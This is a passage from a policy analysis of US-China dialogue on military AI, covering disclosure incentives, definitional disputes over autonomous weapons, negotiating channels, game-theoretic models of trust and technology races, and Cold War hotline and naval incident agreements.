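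Part of the American lead comes from experience. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler write in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the campaigns against Venezuela and Iran demonstrated an American advantage over a Chinese military whose AI ambitions are "untested". An untested force has a different reason for secrecy, because openness might reveal that its systems are worse than its rival fears.

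Chinese officials have long made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In their view, a small arsenal is safer if the enemy does not know exactly how many missiles there are or where they are, so the stronger side should disclose first and disclose more. They also tend to say that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. This fits China's position papers, which state many principles but give no details of Chinese weapons. The same worry about weakness appears in China's 2019 defence white paper, which Kania quotes as warning of "technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap". Officers who share this worry could see a questionnaire about testing as a request to list their weaknesses.

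Some American supporters of dialogue give Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks let Washington see China's "successes and failures" in AI. Without them, she said, Washington would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a sensible argument to make to American sceptics, but a Chinese official could cite it as a reason to refuse talks.

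Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI on the September agenda because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump, by contrast, thinks the United States is too far ahead to share. These views conflict about who is ahead, but either one is a reason to disclose less.

The best approach is to choose measures that are about equally burdensome to both sides, whichever is ahead. Admitting that a boat has stopped obeying commands embarrasses a strong navy as much as a weak one. Exchanges of documents are harder to balance. The Pentagon has already published its review process for autonomous weapons, so handing over the text would reveal nothing new. A Chinese equivalent would be a real disclosure, so Beijing would be giving more than it got, at least in its own view.

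### Terms with more than one meaning

The two governments could agree on the wording of a ban and still disagree about what it forbids. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that picks its own targets, while China's 2018 definition requires a weapon to meet five conditions at once. Kania explains why this excludes nearly everything that armed forces are building. No military seems to want a weapon it can't switch off. A weapon that kills indiscriminately would already violate the laws of war, and one that keeps learning in the field would give the enemy a chance to manipulate what it learns. Beijing could therefore support a ban based on its own definition with little effect on its programmes.

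The People's Liberation Army has a broader term, "AI weapon", which its official dictionary defined in 2011 as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition is closer to the Pentagon's than to the one Chinese diplomats presented in Geneva.

Suppose both governments promised that "neither side will send autonomous weapons within 50 kilometres of the other's warships". The table applies each definition to four weapons, assuming that a weapon must meet all five Chinese conditions to count as autonomous.

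| Weapon | Pentagon definition | China's 2018 definition | PLA's 2011 "AI weapon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that a person steers and fires remotely | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Boat that hunts one type of ship but obeys a recall order | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if it uses AI |
| Drone that nobody can recall and that attacks only radars | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if it uses AI |
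| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, with a crew able to stop it | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on whether its software counts as AI |

Under the American interpretation, the promise would keep many US Navy destroyers away from Chinese ships because they carry such guns, so Washington would have to add an exception. Under the 2018 Chinese interpretation, the promise would rule out none of the four.

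"Human control" also has a range of meanings. In their glossaries for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, American and Chinese experts disagreed about whether a person must confirm each strike. Xi Jinping used the phrase even more broadly at the White House in September, when he said the two countries should ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He was talking about AI as a whole, so an agreement that used his phrase would not settle whether a person must confirm each strike.

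"Strategic stability" is the most political of these terms. Arms control specialists generally use it for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared their published accounts. Washington often uses the term to mean reducing risk between rivals. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said it also meant respecting China's "core interests" and three older joint communiqués, which deal largely with Taiwan. Beijing's account called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, while the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Harding argues that Washington should define stability as the absence of Chinese coercion.

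A pledge to use military AI "consistently with strategic stability" could thus be read in different ways. An American arms controller might think it forbids using software to hunt for the other side's nuclear submarines. A Chinese diplomat might think it forbids selling autonomous drones to Taiwan, and Harding might apply it to Chinese drone flights around the island. Each could in good faith accuse the others of a breach.

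Liu calls the ambiguity in the Beijing texts "mutually useful" because it allowed both sides to claim stability. Ambiguity can work at a summit, but a ship's captain needs a clear rule. Rules about visible actions avoid much of this difficulty. For example, if no uncrewed vessel may come within two kilometres of a crewed warship, nobody has to decide whether the vessel is autonomous.

### Who negotiates, and who commands

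Before the May summit, Chinese analysts expected the two presidents to discuss communication channels for military AI risks, according to *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026). Responsibility for the AI dialogue that followed went to economic officials. Mint reported that Bessent leads on overall relations with China, and he set up the dialogue with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Published accounts of the dialogue name nobody from the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army.

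The two militaries plan their own memorandum on crisis communication, which CBS News listed separately from the AI channel. Neither is explicitly meant for military AI, so both might fail to cover an accident at sea that involves it.

Still, the choice of negotiators has advantages. Bessent and He can take a proposal straight to their presidents, and many AI incidents will probably start in companies. But such contacts depend on a few people. In mid-November the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. A treasury secretary can call a vice-premier about a serious cyberattack, but a naval operations room needs a phone line that is staffed day and night.

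As a remedy, Stokes and Remler suggest that the presidents could have participants in the revived military talks work out detailed principles for AI. CNAS also proposes that working-level experts discuss what human control means in nuclear operations.

Washington would then have to find the right Chinese officers to talk to. The Central Military Commission under Xi, rather than the defence ministry, commands China's forces. Defence Minister Dong Jun, whom Pete Hegseth has spoken to several times, does not sit on the commission. Martina, Hunnicutt and Chu (2026) explain in *Fall of top Chinese general stirs US uncertainty about China's military* that American officials therefore valued contact with the commission's vice-chairmen, above all Zhang Youxia. Xi had let Zhang talk to the Biden administration after a long break in military contacts.

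That contact is no longer available. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced that Zhang was under investigation. He formally left the commission in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that by the time Xi flew to Washington in September, the Communist Party had expelled Zhang and General Liu Zhenli, and key military posts were still vacant.

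After the 2022 party congress, the Central Military Commission consisted of Xi and six others. By February 2026, according to The American Conservative's *‘Zhang Shengmin Is Here to See You’* (2026), only Xi and one general remained, and that general had made his career as a political officer. Liu Zhenli's fall also matters because he ran the Joint Staff Department, which works with the five regional commands, including the one that would receive a notice about a runaway vessel in the South China Sea.

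Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had dealt with Zhang, told Martina and colleagues that Xi might now get bad advice from people who tell him what he wants to hear. This would weaken even a good communication line, because a true and timely American explanation could still fail if no officer was willing to tell Xi it was plausible.

The Chinese embassy's response, according to UNN's *US lost key contact in China's military leadership after Xi Jinping's purges* (2026), is that fighting corruption makes the armed forces stronger and more united. It may do so eventually. The American Conservative argues that stability depends more on the two presidents than on who handles military contacts. The presidents probably do matter more in determining whether channels exist, but they can't respond to every boat that loses its radio link. If anything, the purges strengthen the case for procedures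 tied to a post rather than a person, because a notice addressed to a command's duty officer still has a recipient after the general has gone.

### Chips and Taiwan

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on China's access to AI chips. The limits were meant partly to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia processors abroad. Forecasters expected such rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

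China's commerce ministry said the rules ran counter to the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Washington treats chip controls and AI safety as separate subjects, but that separation is difficult to maintain. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury was therefore asking Beijing to cooperate on AI risks when it had just helped to cut China's access to AI hardware. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan".

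The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead anyway. China's account of it did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), and Xi repeated his line about human control. So a serious dispute over chips did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, at least that week, though it may have affected plans for the officials' session due later that month.

The next test may come when the trade-war truce expires on 10 January. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's language in May about stability as partly an effort to prevent new tariffs and export controls. If Beijing also talks about AI to prevent them, each new control gives it less reason to continue.

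The dispute over Taiwan threatens military talks more directly. At the White House in September, Xi asked Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence and called for regular communication between the two militaries, DNA India reported. Trump had been holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he called a "very good negotiating chip".

Either decision on that package could harm the talks. If Trump approves it, Beijing may suspend military contacts, as it did for 17 months after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If he keeps withholding it, critics will say he is trading Taiwan's security for dialogue. Democrats have already called for its release, and CNA found that the midterm elections had left Trump less room to bargain.

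Governments are tempted to suspend contacts because doing so is visible, easy to reverse and requires little sacrifice. But a dispute over Taiwan also makes encounters between ships and aircraft more likely. Negotiators could reduce this danger by separating the hotline from the dialogue, with a clause in the memorandum stating that both commands will keep answering calls even if ministers stop meeting. Beijing might ignore the clause in a crisis, but it would have to break a specific promise to do so.

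### The critics' case and the 2015 cyber agreement

American critics say talks reward Beijing. Harding warns against a stability that restrains American responses while Chinese pressure continues. He wants Washington to judge China by the commitments it carries out, and notes that after the May summit Chinese soybean purchases were slow and a Boeing deal reportedly ran into trouble. On this view, a new dialogue gives Xi recognition and time, and American officials a reason to put off anything that might upset him.

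Stokes and Remler, writing for CNAS, reply that Washington can also use diplomacy to send firm messages and tell a rival how it would respond to particular actions. Recent events support both sides. The talks did not stop Washington from issuing the November chip rule, even on the eve of a summit, but the Taiwan package shows that the critics' fear is reasonable.

A second complaint is that agreements bind only Washington. Congress, auditors or reporters might well expose the Pentagon if it broke a promise about AI, but China has no comparable outside checks on its army. Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press for responsible behaviour without limiting American capabilities.

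That reply was stronger before June 2026, when Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons. If the new version drops a safeguard that Washington has also promised to Beijing, the promise would restrict the United States more than its own policy does. Whether that would be bad depends on the safeguard. Few American officials, for example, want software to decide on a nuclear launch, whatever China does.

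Critics often cite the cyber agreement of September 2015, and Stokes and Remler themselves count it as part of Beijing's "poor record". Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its companies, but they did not ban spying for national security. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline on cybercrime.

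The effect of the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is disputed. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Washington had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi Jinping was reorganising the armed forces, so either could explain some of the fall. Hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of violating the agreement, which Beijing denied. At best, the agreement, backed by the threat of sanctions, reduced commercial theft for a year or two.

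The agreement bodes ill for some measures but has little bearing on others. It asked China to stop taking something valuable that it could keep taking in secret, though victims could often find traces of the intruder. A promise to keep weapons below a certain level of autonomy would create a similar temptation to cheat and leave less evidence of cheating, so the critics are right to distrust it.

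Neither country has to give up a capability to notify the other of an incident. If China never sent a notice, the United States would lose little, provided it had not made concessions on chips or Taiwan to get the agreement and its officers did not assume that silence meant nothing had gone wrong.

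## What formal models say about openness between rivals

A government that receives a reassuring message from a rival has to decide whether to believe it and, if so, whether to act differently. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these two decisions. A model gives each state a few options and a number for how much it values each outcome. Nobody can measure those numbers for the United States or China, but changing them one at a time shows when openness could change what a state does.

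### When restraint pays

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the standard account, begins with Rousseau's story of hunters who have surrounded a stag. They will all eat well if everyone stays in position, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave has good reason to leave too. Jervis adds that governments have a further reason to worry, since today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

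Planners can easily overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the case where neither did.

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to test a new AI weapon fully (restrain) or rush it into service (race). Each state does best if both restrain, which gives it a payoff of 4. It gets 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone.

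Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to the other showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint end up racing. Better information about each other's intentions could change that.

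If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, and restraint would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so if the two states play only once, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

Jervis lists other ways to change the calculation, and two of them are in the table below.

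| Change to the original game | Restraint pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Restraining alone is less costly (1 instead of 0) | 50% |
| A race is worse for both (1 instead of 2) | 50% |
| Racing alone is more rewarding (5 instead of 3) | Never |

The second row matters because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Governments are often divided over whether they could survive it. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

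Repeating the game can sustain cooperation even when racing alone yields 5. Suppose that each year's payoff matters 80% as much as the previous year's, and that both states race forever once one catches the other cheating. Permanent restraint is then worth 20 in total. Cheating is worth less than that, 18.9, if it stays hidden for four years, but 20.1 if it stays hidden for five. This result is worrying because changes to a weapon's software are so hard for outsiders to see.

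Recent models of AI competition reach different conclusions largely because they assume different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down alone always loses, so both end up with as little safety as possible. The formula puts no value on avoiding an accident, which largely determines the pessimistic result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) includes the harm from losing control of a superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) and argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. This model also leaves out a good deal, including uncertainty about which country is ahead and by how much.

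### What a signal is worth

If a state's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival, the rival needs a way to earn that trust. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk to cooperate than untrustworthy states are. They can do so by taking steps that an untrustworthy state would usually avoid.

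For example, suppose Chinese officials think the United States is equally likely to be a restrained state or a racing one. Washington then delays a weapon for a year of extra tests, and Beijing can observe the delay. Assume that restrained states would do this 90% of the time and racing states 30%. Out of 100 possible cases, 45 restrained states and 15 racing ones would delay. Given the delay, the probability that the United States is restrained is therefore 45 out of 60, or 75%.

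If racing states would take the step 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60% (45 out of 75). If they would take it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 50%, because both kinds of state are then equally likely to take the step.

In the original game, Beijing also restrains itself if it is 75% confident that Washington will, but not if it is only 60% confident. At 60%, Beijing would trust Washington more than before and still race. A confidence-building measure can therefore reduce mistrust without changing what either side builds.

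A promise that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can check is close to the 90% case, since a racing government would be happy to make it too. The Shenzhen understanding on human control, as Scott Bessent described it, is a promise of this kind. Publishing orders to the armed forces would be better evidence, because a government that meant to break its word would have to mislead its own officers or countermand the orders later. A lavish summit does little to distinguish the two kinds of government, despite its high cost, because it costs both about the same.

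Words alone are more useful when neither side gains by lying. If two captains want to avoid a collision and only need to agree on which way to turn, a radio call is enough.

Kydd's later version of the model lets states build trust in stages. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present it with simple payoffs. A state, whether benign or hostile, gets 0 if neither side cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its rival. The states play once for small stakes and then again for full stakes.

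The difficulty is choosing how much to stake in the first round. If each side sees only a 10% chance that the other is benign, these payoffs imply that the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. Below 20%, a hostile state has reason to cooperate at first so that it can cheat when more is at stake. Above 25%, a benign state will not take the risk. If each side instead sees a 25% chance that the other is benign, the range widens to between 50% and 100%.

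In Kydd's model, a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. The step may be hard to find in practice, because no diplomat can tell whether an exchange of test procedures is worth 15% or 22% of what is at stake in military AI. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted, but players cooperated less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust did more damage than it predicts.

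*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts older signalling games to a state that may gain a decisive advantage from AI. Its rival does not know whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. Honest reports about drifting patrol boats would be a welcome first step, but even a long record of them would be weak evidence of how the state would use such an advantage.

### Silence and private misunderstandings

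A missing signal of restraint can count against an honest state, just as a missing incident notice can. In the example of the delayed weapon, 5 restrained states and 35 racing ones would not take the step. If Washington did not take it, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington was restrained would therefore fall from 50% to 12.5%, or 5 of the 40.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a formal example of how the ability to disclose information can do harm. An AI system knows something about a defender and can reveal it publicly before an attacker decides what to do. The defender would be better off without the system. After seeing the facts, the AI has an incentive to disclose what it knows, so a plan to stay silent in every case is not credible. The problem disappears if the AI can commit in advance to revealing nothing.

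Governments could face a similar problem with test results. A navy that published its results in good years would invite suspicion the first time it stopped. If both sides agreed beforehand on what they would report and what they would always withhold, neither would have much reason to be suspicious when a result was missing.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) makes a stronger case for talking. In the paper, "mistrust" means uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. "Misperception" has a narrower meaning than usual, an imperfect view of what the rival has done. "Misunderstanding" is uncertainty about what the rival saw or how far it trusts you.

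A Chinese crew might misread the turn of an American drone boat as an attack run, leading Beijing to send more ships. If Washington doesn't know about the misreading, it will see the ships as unprovoked aggression and respond in kind, whereas if it knows, it can discount them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in a repeated game between two states, the players can return to cooperation after misperceptions that both sides know about, but private misperceptions can trap them in lasting conflict.

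Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that tragic conflicts, those between states that only want security, are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold over time, because tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even when misperceptions become very rare. This is a good argument for a two-way incident channel. A Chinese officer who reports "your boat appeared to attack us" gives Washington useful information, even if nobody yet knows why the boat turned.

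### When openness exposes a state to attack

Inspection could offer a way out of the security dilemma, since a state that can see its rival complying does not need to trust it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse inspection because an inspector who checks that a base contains no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In a formal model of arms control, one state might secretly arm and the other wants to make sure that it does not. Any deal requires a level of openness between a minimum and a maximum. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that it deters it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

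As a simplified example, suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats successfully and loses 2 if it is caught. It will comply only if the chance of getting caught is at least 60%. If spies and satellites provide a 70% chance, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If they provide only a 20% chance, inspections must raise it to at least 60%. But if inspections that raised the chance above 50% would also reveal how to defeat the state's defences, no level of openness is acceptable to both sides.

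One surprising result is that without this danger, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything. On this account, the main obstacle is that inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance.

Coe and Vaynman find several real negotiations in which inspections to verify arms limits could also threaten the inspected state's security. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyard. They did not agree to limit aircraft or armies, partly because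 Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that limits are harder to monitor when the capability is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian, and they expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Military AI has all three features. The problem should also be worse for a secretive state, because an inspector would learn more there than in a country with a free press. That would make Beijing's reluctance understandable even if it did not intend to cheat.

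Clever design can sometimes limit what monitoring reveals. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed to more limited access, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state had complied, though both sides would have to believe that spies had not penetrated it. According to a summary by New Books Network, Vaynman has since argued in a 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can make arms control possible.

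Most confidence-building measures avoid half of this problem because they require no minimum level of openness. An incident notice, for example, does not have to prove that a navy is obeying a limit. It can still reveal too much, which is a reason to start with positions and times and leave out details of target recognition.

### Races for a new technology

A well-known model suggests that knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, although much of the case for openness rests on the idea that states race because they overestimate their rivals. Albert Einstein, for example, later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

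*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of ability, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at half enmity, midway between a disaster and its own win.

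For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster. The first column is the highest ability a team can have. A higher maximum makes ability matter more compared with cutting corners.

| Highest ability | Enmity | Neither team knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1.5 | Full | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | Half | 0% | 33% | 30% |

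When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take the most risk, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's ability, the leader skimps on safety whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. At half enmity and an ability limit of 1.5, openness lowers the risk slightly. But the change in enmity lowers the risk by 17 to 22 percentage points, while the change in openness moves it by only two or three.

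In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows luck to affect the outcome of a race between two states. It adds a parameter, decisiveness, for how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time when it is 10.

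Openness leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners to win if they discover they are close. When a small lead is unlikely to settle the race, states gain little from skipping tests, even against a close rival. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' abilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead settles the race, reached about 6. Above that level, public knowledge was more dangerous.

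Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Real openness might have prevented this buildup. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed Washington that the race was close and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had given low priority. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they do not test the model because they were picked to fit it.

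If the model is right, openness is safest when the gap is wide, but that is also when the leader is least willing to share. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager (2022), explores a possible bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in related work by Stafford and others, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

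Military AI also differs from these races because it has no single finish line. Both navies will deploy uncrewed vessels, and either could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the loser's safety choices matter too, and find that both states then invest less in safety because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution.

These models are about knowledge of a rival's ability, whereas an exchange of test procedures would mostly reveal how careful the rival is. The models do not show that sharing this second kind of information would be dangerous. The risk is that a detailed account of the tests would also reveal how advanced the programme is.

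### From the models to Washington and Beijing

An observer cannot tell which game two states are playing just by watching them race. In the original game, a state that sees only an even chance of its rival holding back will race out of fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do. A foreign intelligence agency would see the same budgets and hurried tests in both cases. It could tell the games apart only if the rival offered convincing reassurance, because the state would then slow down in the original game but keep racing in the prisoner's dilemma.

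Qi Haotian's view that both countries want to change the balance in their own favour points towards the prisoner's dilemma. But which game applies probably varies by subject. Neither navy gains anything from an accidental collision, so rules for uncrewed vessels look more like the stag hunt. Being the only side with software that finds targets faster than the enemy can is much more tempting. The two governments could therefore have good reason to cooperate on accidents but little reason to slow their targeting programmes.

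The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker who knows the rules of the game. But the Treasury may send a reassuring signal while the navy does something alarming, and an officer in Beijing may be afraid to report either accurately. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know how decisive the race is, and leave out spying and voluntary disclosure. They suggest that one state might cut corners simply because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive.

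That possibility has become more worrying. Their 2023 paper warned against hype about rapid progress and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, but AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. Pete Hegseth's January memo put speed ahead of caution, as one would expect from a government that thinks a small lead could be decisive. In the model, publishing progress is most likely to backfire when a government believes this.

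A lead in some systems is also more decisive than a lead in others. Slightly better navigation software for patrol boats would hardly decide a war, so the two navies could probably share information about it without setting off a race. A breakthrough in finding submarines might be decisive, and if either government learned that the other was close to one, it would have a strong reason to skip tests.

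## The record of Cold War measures and comparisons across countries

The United States and the Soviet Union tried most kinds of confidence-building measure with each other, and historians can now read many of the records. This evidence comes from real governments rather than from a model, but nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the measures.

### The hotline in two wars

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between their leaders. The hotline was a teletype link. Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that a telephone seemed riskier, because a leader might speak in anger or an interpreter might make a mistake.

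American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. The best case for the hotline comes from 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson was sending carrier aircraft towards the ship, which Moscow could have mistaken for an American entry into the war, so he explained their purpose to Kosygin. Kosygin, who had not yet heard of the attack, passed the message to Egypt.

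Another exchange only partly succeeded. Soviet media were repeating an Egyptian charge that American planes had joined the Israeli attack, and Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no American involvement, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept arguing against a claim that Moscow had already dropped.

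On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. The two sides sent six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed American decisions. The hotline carried the threat as quickly as the replies, and the exchange moved too fast for other sources of information to keep up. A KGB officer was under orders to sound out an American official over lunch about Washington's likely reaction to Soviet intervention, but by lunchtime the exchange was nearly over.

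Simon and Simon count 11 Cold War episodes in which either side used the hotline, but only the 1967 messages are readily available to researchers. Sources disagree on even basic facts about the others. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* lists the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 as one of them, while a historian quoted in DW's *Ukraine war* says leaders used the telephone in both the 1967 and 1973 wars. The surviving messages show that he is wrong about 1967. In 1973 Leonid Brezhnev did send a hotline message on 23 October, complaining that Israel had broken a ceasefire. But at the most dangerous point, both governments chose to frighten each other rather than explain themselves over the hotline. The next night Brezhnev warned through the Soviet embassy that Moscow might send troops by itself, and Washington responded by raising the alert level of its forces around the world,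 including nuclear ones.

### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near an American carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, and the bomber's crew died. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. The talks led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972.

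In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy lawyer, describes the rules of the US-Soviet agreement. Ships must stay "well clear" of each other, though the text specifies no distance. They must not get in the way of a formation or of a carrier launching aircraft. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. A ship watching another must not endanger or embarrass it. The two navies also agreed on signals, including flags, so that a captain could announce a manoeuvre to a crew that spoke another language.

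The agreement also requires three to five days' notice of dangerous activity on the high seas, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two navies meet every year to review them.

This annual meeting survived the end of détente, the 1970s period of better relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight Soviet violations against one ship, the USS *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that skipping it would let Moscow say Washington had broken the agreement. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded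 Afghanistan. Winkler (2022) recounts the episode in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

The usual claim is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Pedrozo repeats this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, without saying what counted as an incident. Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this one's success, but his figure is second-hand. Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*, a 2017 history by Winkler, gives just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, some of them involving China, or about seven a year, a much lower rate. Either incidents kept falling quickly after 1974 or, more likely, the two counts use different definitions.

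The starting year also matters, because the agreement looks more effective when compared with the bad years just before it than with 1969. Dangerous encounters had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before formal talks began, partly because of American statements of concern, according to Redden and Saunders (2012) in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*. Encounters rose again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in a worldwide exercise.

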